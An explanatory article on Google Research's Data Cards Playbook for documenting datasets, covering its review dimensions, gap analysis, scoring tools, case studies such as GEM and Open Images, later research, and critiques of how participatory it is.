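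Google Research's *Root Cause Analysis* works backwards from a bad outcome using a fishbone diagram, in which possible causes branch off a line leading to the problem. If software often misunderstood older callers, the branches might include too few recordings, noisy phone lines, and transcribers who didn't know the dialect. Each cause needs a different solution. For example, more recordings wouldn't help much if the transcripts were wrong.

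Averages can hide such problems, so Google's *Module 3*, the online lab for this part of the Playbook, recommends breaking results down by group and by combinations of characteristics. The non-profit could report error rates by age and dialect together, starting with the groups that matter most to the intended use, and explain how others can repeat the analysis.

### When to update the card

Google Research's user guide recommends revisiting a card about every six months to add new labels, subsets, uses and risks. Teams should update the card sooner after events covered by Google Research's *Scenario Maturity Checklist*, such as the removal of data, a newly discovered skew, surprising results in a new field, and changes to a source or to the rules on access and retention. If a caller withdrew consent, the non-profit would have to delete the recording and correct the counts. Google Research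 also advises teams to plan what will happen to old versions of a dataset and their cards.

### Reviewing the card on five dimensions

In the Audit module, people from outside the team review the finished card. Pushkarna and colleagues initially gave each new card to two reviewers who didn't know the dataset but were usually skilled at handling data or familiar with the field. Despite this expertise, their comments tended to be observations and speculation, which producers often couldn't turn into changes.

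The researchers therefore worked with subject experts, data reviewers and others at Google to identify 98 concepts that people use to assess datasets and their documentation. They removed 13 concepts about usability and eight about user experience, which their design objectives already covered. They sorted the remaining 77 into 20 clusters of related ideas, then grouped the clusters into five dimensions. These are the definitions in Google Research's *Dimensions Rubric*, in simplified form:

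| Dimension | What the reviewer judges | Points to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Whether the producers took responsibility and made reasoned decisions | Authorship, maintenance, intentions |
| Utility or use | Whether readers can tell if the dataset suits their task | Applications, usability, needs of society |
| Quality | Whether readers from different backgrounds can understand how rigorous and complete the dataset is | Validity, reliability, reproducibility |
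| Impact or consequences of use | Whether readers know what results to expect, including harmful ones | Effectiveness, benefits to groups, relevance |
| Risk and recommendations | Whether readers know the risks and have enough information to weigh the alternatives | Size of the risk, harm to groups, mitigation |

Two reviewers rate each dimension as Poor, Borderline, Average, Solid or Outstanding. (The 2022 paper has "Good" instead of "Solid".) They give evidence for each rating and recommend improvements. The slides allow five minutes per dimension, which seems short for a long card.

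The evidence and recommendations make the review useful to producers. One reviewer rated a card "Average" for utility because it explained how to get the dataset but not which uses suited it, and recommended adding examples. Pushkarna and colleagues found that reviewers gave more structured feedback when they used the dimensions, and that several felt more confident in their assessments. The paper does not report whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

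A reviewer of the non-profit's card might write:

> **Risk and recommendations: Borderline.** *Evidence:* The card gives the number of callers under 25 and explains that transcribers removed names from the transcripts. It has no warning that software may work less well for young callers, or that neighbours could recognise a voice. *Next steps:* Report error rates by age, describe the risk of recognition and recommend safeguards.

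The team can add the warnings in an afternoon, but the voices will still be recognisable, so it decides to release the recordings only to people who agree not to identify callers. The review has changed the terms of release as well as the card. Pushkarna and colleagues likewise found that expert reviewers suggested improvements to the datasets themselves.

Teams can also apply the dimensions to a blank template. In Google Research's *Dimensions Evaluation*, part of Inspect, teams estimate how much data fluency and domain expertise a reader would need, instead of giving an overall rating. If understanding the risks required a data fluency of 4 out of 5, the adviser, who scored 2, would need plainer explanations.

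### Looking for additions and gaps

Google Research's *Value Additions* helps a team identify what its card offers beyond the template and existing documents. The group spends ten minutes on each of five kinds of information: customisations, processes, performance, reasons for decisions, and alternatives the team rejected. Google Research treats departures from the template as possible signs of a card's particular value. These departures differ from the rewording and deletion that caused so much trouble, because the worksheet is for information "over and above what was asked for". If the non-profit explained why it had rejected automatic transcription, for example, readers would learn something new and the existing questions would stay the same.

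Reviewers look for omissions with Google Research's *Evaluation Gaps in ML Practice*, which adapts a framework by Hutchinson and colleagues for evaluating machine-learning models. It links six assumptions to eight gaps:

| Assumption | In plain terms | What the card may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only direct, measurable effects matter | The values behind the dataset; assessments of ethics, privacy and human rights |
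| Abstractability from context | Data can leave out its social setting | How people and systems interact; the producers' own experience and views |
| Input myopia | Each feature matters independently of the others | Results for combinations of characteristics |
| Quantifiability | Numbers can capture every effect on people | Harms and benefits that have no common scale |
| Failure cases are equivalent | All errors are equally serious | Which errors do the most harm |
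| Test data validity | Test conditions match actual use | Differences between the dataset and current conditions |

Reviewers have ten minutes to describe each gap, identify the readers affected, find its source and suggest a remedy. They then choose the three largest gaps. The exercise takes about an hour and a half.

The slides give the same test question, about whether the card covers only measurable or direct effects, for consequentialism, equivalent failures and test data validity, apparently because of a copying error. The question suits only consequentialism, so a facilitator should write new ones for the other two. For equivalent failures, the non-profit could ask whether the card separates trivial errors, such as software mishearing a greeting, from serious ones, such as mishearing a pesticide dose, which could ruin a crop.

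### Comparing the scores and ratings

A team can also score its finished card for usability with Google Research's *Heuristics Scorecard*, which has a maximum of 120 points. The scorecard uses the same four heuristics as the template test, but its criteria concern readers. For example, a card is "effective" if readers can find appropriate answers in it, not if producers can give them, as in the template test.

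These scores can show whether a card is clear, well organised and easy to use, and they help reviewers compare drafts. They are a poor way to compare teams, since each team scores its own work. A card can also score well but lack the information a reader needs to make a sound decision. The dimension ratings are better at revealing missing information, although they depend on the reviewers' judgement and may not show how easily a newcomer can find an answer.

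Neither method reliably catches false statements. If the linguist had copied "All speakers are adults" from another card, the sentence would be clear, concise and relevant, and a reviewer who had never seen the dataset would have no reason to doubt it. Someone who knows the recordings needs to check the answers against the data and the linked documents.

Google Research suggests comparing usability scores with readers' satisfaction and revising the template or writing guidelines if the two differ widely. But neither measure establishes what readers will conclude, and even satisfied readers can misunderstand a card. Google Research's *Evaluate with Readers* therefore recommends giving people realistic tasks, including a simplified one for someone with little knowledge of data or the field, who thinks aloud while using the card.

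The non-profit could ask the data-protection adviser to read the card and say whether a company may use the recordings to identify callers by their voices. The terms of release do not allow this, so if the adviser answers yes, the team needs to rewrite the card, even if it scored well.

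## Use outside Google and the evidence that it works

An outside team can download the Playbook's slides, templates and Card Builder, and use Google's online labs, without contacting the company. The team would need to edit the full Data Card template, which Pushkarna and colleagues supply as a Word document, before using it. The sample card on Google Research's site has fields for a "Retention Plan ID", a "Policy Exception bug" and exemption codes such as "EMPLOYEE_DATA". These fields probably come from Google's internal procedures, and the non-profit with the recorded advice calls would have nothing to put in them.

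### What a team must supply

The sessions need a facilitator. Google Research's slides for mapping stakeholders include notes on which slides to skip and when to switch to another activity, so the facilitator needs to prepare beforehand. The facilitator also has less chance to contribute, so the project manager would be the best choice at the non-profit, where the linguist and the engineer know most of the answers.

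The sessions also take a lot of staff time. If the non-profit's three producers and two outside readers attended all six and a half hours needed for an eight-lens template, they would spend a combined 32.5 hours before anyone answered a question about the calls. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* warns that documentation requirements can keep out people who have little experience writing documentation or few people to advise them.

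Finding readers to take part can be harder than finding the time. A speech engineer at a software company has little reason to spend a day on someone else's unfinished dataset, so the non-profit might have to settle for a short interview.

Finally, producers need a reason to keep the card up to date. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) found that the quality of cards depends partly on whether the organisation sets minimum requirements, rewards the work, trains people and provides somewhere to share the results. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites recent studies that found documentation inconsistent, incomplete and without a clear purpose or organisational incentives. The Playbook's brief can give a card a purpose, but only an employer, funder or publisher can reward people for maintaining it. The foundation that pays for the non-profit's project could,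 for example, make its final payment depend on an updated card.

### GEM, the main outside case

GEM is a benchmark for natural-language generation, the branch of AI concerned with producing text. It brings together datasets from many research groups so people can compare models on the same tasks. In 2021, its organisers adapted their first card template from one by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. Contributors filled in a text file using instructions in a separate guide. As the benchmark grew, the organisers found that contributors needed more help to write good cards.

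For the second version, Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *GEMv2*, examined the old template and the finished cards using the Playbook's five dimensions. They identified six improvements:

- **Accountability:** state who will maintain a card when its dataset changes, proves faulty or goes out of use.
- **Utility:** show the recommended way to evaluate models on the dataset prominently.
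- **Quality:** set up a process for checking that cards are complete and good enough.
- **Impact:** explain that GEM's organisers are curators, not editors, and that criticism concerns the data and not its creators.
- **Risk and recommendations:** say more about personal information.
- **Risk and recommendations:** explain how the dataset differs from others with a similar purpose.

They then rewrote the template and sorted its questions into telescopic, periscopic and microscopic ones by the expected length of the answer. This is simpler than the Playbook's method, which distinguishes between general attributes, specific observations and reasons. The two methods will usually put a question in the same category, but they can differ when a short answer gives a reason.

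The organisers also replaced the text file with an interactive form. It explains each field, shows the writer's progress and asks some questions only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. For example, a writer who reports a risk of personal information must then say what kind. The published cards have three columns, one for each type of question. GEM requires documentation for every dataset, and its contributors produced the cards and the data-loading software during a month-long hackathon. The benchmark grew from 13 datasets to 40, although the organisers also introduced several technical changes that made it easier to add data.

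The structured answers allowed Gehrmann and colleagues to compare datasets. On twenty cards, the writers answered that personal information was unlikely or definitely absent, and on ten, that it was likely or definitely present. Writers of two cards in the first group justified their answer by saying that the data was in the public domain, but several datasets in the second group also contained only public-domain data. Writers apparently disagreed about what counted as personal information, despite the form's explanations. The format made this disagreement easy to find.

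GEM is good evidence that people can apply the dimensions and scopes to a large collection of datasets, but weaker evidence for the workshops. When the Playbook launched, Pushkarna and Zaldivar wrote that its activities had produced GEM's cards, but Gehrmann and colleagues describe using the dimensions and scopes without mentioning a workshop. They also don't report whether readers made better decisions with the new cards. The case isn't fully independent of Google either, because Gehrmann worked at Google Research and Pushkarna was one of the paper's many co-authors.

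The form may have stopped working. An undated copy of GEM's page on Hugging Face, from 2024 or later, lists it with a "Runtime error". An organisation that builds its own tool has to maintain both the tool and the cards.

### Two Google teams that used the activities

The clearest accounts of the activities in use come from inside Google. According to Pushkarna and Zaldivar, a data operations team used early versions of the lens and scope activities to write its own template. The team then used the template throughout its work, starting well before it had a finished dataset. Research teams used the template to request datasets, vendors to supply information about their labelling, and managers to track progress and approvals.

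If staff need the document to get a request approved or to receive labels from a vendor, they will fill in much of it as part of their ordinary work. This may solve the problem of incentives better than reminding them to update the card. The non-profit could do something similar by recording each batch of transcripts on the card when it arrives.

A data governance group working on a health project used more advanced versions of the activities. It interviewed stakeholders and chose some of them to help design its documentation. The group then voted on lenses, mainly to rule out typical questions and find the unusual ones that mattered for health data and for its managers' decisions. It added these questions to the descriptions already in its data repositories. Other organisations with an established catalogue could likewise improve their existing records without introducing a separate card.

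Both accounts are short. They show that teams can adapt the activities to quite different jobs, but Pushkarna and Zaldivar don't say how long the work took, how many people took part or whether the documentation improved.

### Two cases of making a card

The 2022 paper's two case studies are more detailed, but they are about making Data Cards and don't describe any of the Playbook's workshops. The first covers a set of photographs of people from Open Images, for research into whether software detects some groups less reliably than others. Annotators drew a box around each person and labelled the person's perceived gender and age range.

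The dataset was already complete when internal ethics reviewers recommended a data card. Its creators knew it well, but their analyses were scattered across several documents. They spent a few days putting the information into a readable form. The card showed that annotators had marked about 40% of the age labels "unknown". The reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable, so they asked how annotators had decided when to use the label.

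High numbers of unknowns turned out to be fairly typical of such datasets. The team attributed them to the size of the boxes, as many people were too small in the picture for their age or gender to be determined. The producers added a section on box sizes, with charts. According to the card, reproduced in the preprint by Pushkarna and colleagues, 48.5% of the boxes with both age and gender unknown covered less than 1% of the image, compared with 17.2% of those with both known. Size therefore explains only part of the problem, and another reason given in the card is that something in the picture may hide a person from view.

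The card lists 100,000 images and 454,331 boxes, while the paper's text gives 100,000 boxes across 30,000 images. The paper's figures probably cover only the boxes that were missing from the original Open Images, since the card lists almost 100,000 of these in 30,474 images. The card also has a small error in the share of boxes with an unknown age, which it gives as 42% although its count of 182,828 is 40.2% of the total. Reviewers can easily miss such a mistake, but software that calculated the percentage from the counts would have avoided it.

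The second case is a collection of Wikipedia biographies for testing translation software. A team of engineers and a product manager had noticed that some models relied on names to classify a person's gender, and that earlier datasets contained too few names that were uncommon in English or came from outside America. They wanted a more geographically diverse dataset, and a card to stop model developers from making wrong assumptions about the dataset's purpose and its definition of gender.

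Writing the card took about 20 hours, though the wider project took longer because the questions made the team rethink parts of the dataset. Experts pointed out that a biography doesn't always make a person's gender clear, so the team agreed to base its labels on gendered words in the text, using "masculine", "feminine" and, for biographies of groups, "neutral". The card explains why the dataset doesn't include non-binary people.

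In both cases, outsiders' questions led to a better explanation of the data, and in the second they also changed the dataset. The translation team found that some discussions of the card were really about the dataset and would have helped at the design stage. Both teams felt that writing a card at the end added a lot of work. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend making the card alongside the dataset, and the cases support this advice well. They don't show whether a workshop is better than an ordinary review for bringing out such questions.

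The cases offer little evidence about readers either. The producers of the photograph dataset had no access to the people who would use it. Some of those people later said they found the card useful and asked for templates, but the paper doesn't report how many, or what they did differently because of the card.

### Organisations that adopted cards without the activities

Pushkarna and colleagues write that public and private organisations have tried to adopt "similar constructs" since the first Data Card, and cite GEM, Hugging Face and the US defence department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Hugging Face and JAIC don't appear to have used the Playbook's activities.

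In September 2021, JAIC announced in *Enabling AI with Data Cards* that it had recently adopted data cards and begun to develop its own process for them. The article mentions neither Google nor the Playbook. It also describes data cards as an overview of a model's uses and limitations, which fits model cards better.

Hugging Face developed its template from model cards and from data statements, a format for describing language datasets. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* cites the Playbook only as related work. Unlike a workshop, the company's approach is to publish cards with the placeholder "More Information Needed" and let other people fill the gaps later. This suits a public collection, where the person who uploads a dataset may not have created it, but only the creators can fill some of the gaps.

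Researchers still cite Data Cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them in passing as "team-facing documentation", but recommends that registries require a datasheet for every training dataset. This suggests that the format is known, but it doesn't show that teams are using the Playbook.

### How far recent research supports the method

No independent team appears to have tested the Playbook's activities, and no outside organisation other than GEM seems to have published an account of using any part of them. Pushkarna and colleagues describe their evidence as "qualitative and anecdotal". They call for quantitative measures of the cards' value and for studies with more people. They report that more Google employees began making cards voluntarily after seeing finished ones, but give no figures.

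Some recent research supports parts of the method. *Datasheets Aren't Enough (2025)* argues that datasheets have no standard way to score a dataset's quality, and that many creators document their annotators only superficially. The Playbook's review on five dimensions partly fills this gap, because reviewers must justify their ratings with evidence. However, they mainly rate the information in the card, so a poor dataset with an honest and thorough card could still score well.

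Other research concerns the Playbook's advice to automate some answers and leave others to people. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write data cards and model cards from research papers. They compared the results with reference cards that a group of models, including two of the ten, had compiled from the papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. On average, the models filled in more than 70% of the expected fields on explicitly stated subjects such as a model's details and performance, but fewer than half on ethics and maintenance. All ten wrote worse data cards than model cards, partly because papers tend to include little about how a dataset was made and is maintained.

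The models were fairly small and dated from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues found that giving a model the additional documents hardly helped, which suggests that it had trouble finding and combining information it had already been given. Better models can overcome that problem, but they can't fill gaps in the documents. It makes sense to have a model draft the card from existing documents and to spend the workshop on what is missing. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

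### How participatory the Playbook is

The Playbook involves more people in documentation than usual, but most of them work with data or make decisions about it. Pushkarna and colleagues restrict Data Cards to readers with access to technical expertise, though possible readers include non-engineers such as investigative journalists and community representatives. Users of the resulting products appear on the stakeholder map but don't have to attend the activities.

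Birhane, Isaac and colleagues criticise this form of participation in *Power to the People?* (2022). They thought the activities in an early version of the Playbook could encourage critical reflection and build trust. But because the main aim is a better dataset, participants receive predefined roles and clear tasks, with little room to negotiate the larger purpose of an AI system. For example, a well-documented dataset can still help to build software that targets refugees. All of Birhane's co-authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind.

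Birhane and colleagues contrast the Playbook with a project by Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. The community then refused to give companies the recordings. It insisted that Māori people should build any technology that used them, and that the technology must directly benefit Māori people. The speakers decided who could use the data and why, as well as how to describe it.

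Pushkarna and colleagues leave users out because users need different explanations and controls, inside the product. That is a good reason not to write the card for them, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Someone who would never read a table of dialect counts may still have a strong view on whether a company should get the recordings. The non-profit's 320 callers are in much the same position as the Māori speakers. A workshop with only the producers, the speech engineer and the data-protection adviser can produce an excellent card for a dataset that the callers would not have wanted published.

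A similar criticism applies to toolkits in general. *From Reflection to Repair (2026)*, a review of research on dataset documentation tools, cites a finding by Balayn and colleagues that fairness toolkits can narrow people's idea of a problem to what the tool supports. The Playbook is less restrictive than a fixed checklist because teams write their own questions. But its activities are designed to produce a card, and a group that follows them closely may never discuss whether the dataset should exist.

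Pushkarna and Zaldivar write that the activities give a card's readers a say in what transparency means for a dataset, and that the Playbook is not a complete solution for fairness or accountability. The Playbook is participatory in this fairly modest sense. A team that also wants the people represented in the data to take part can invite them, but it should do so before deciding to publish and give them the power to say no.

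### Whether Google still maintains it

The Playbook remains available, but there is little sign of active development. In its GitHub repository, Pushkarna and colleagues describe it as "being actively developed", yet the FAQ section still reads "Coming Soon". Ecosyste.ms lists no change after May 2024, though its last check was in August 2024. At that time, 171 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub and 42 had copied it, a modest following for a toolkit from a company of Google's size.

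The note on the home page, which calls the Playbook a historical example, is more recent than the repository's notice and a better guide to the Playbook's status. A new team should treat the Playbook as a finished resource, save its own copies of the slides and templates, and expect to correct any mistakes itself.
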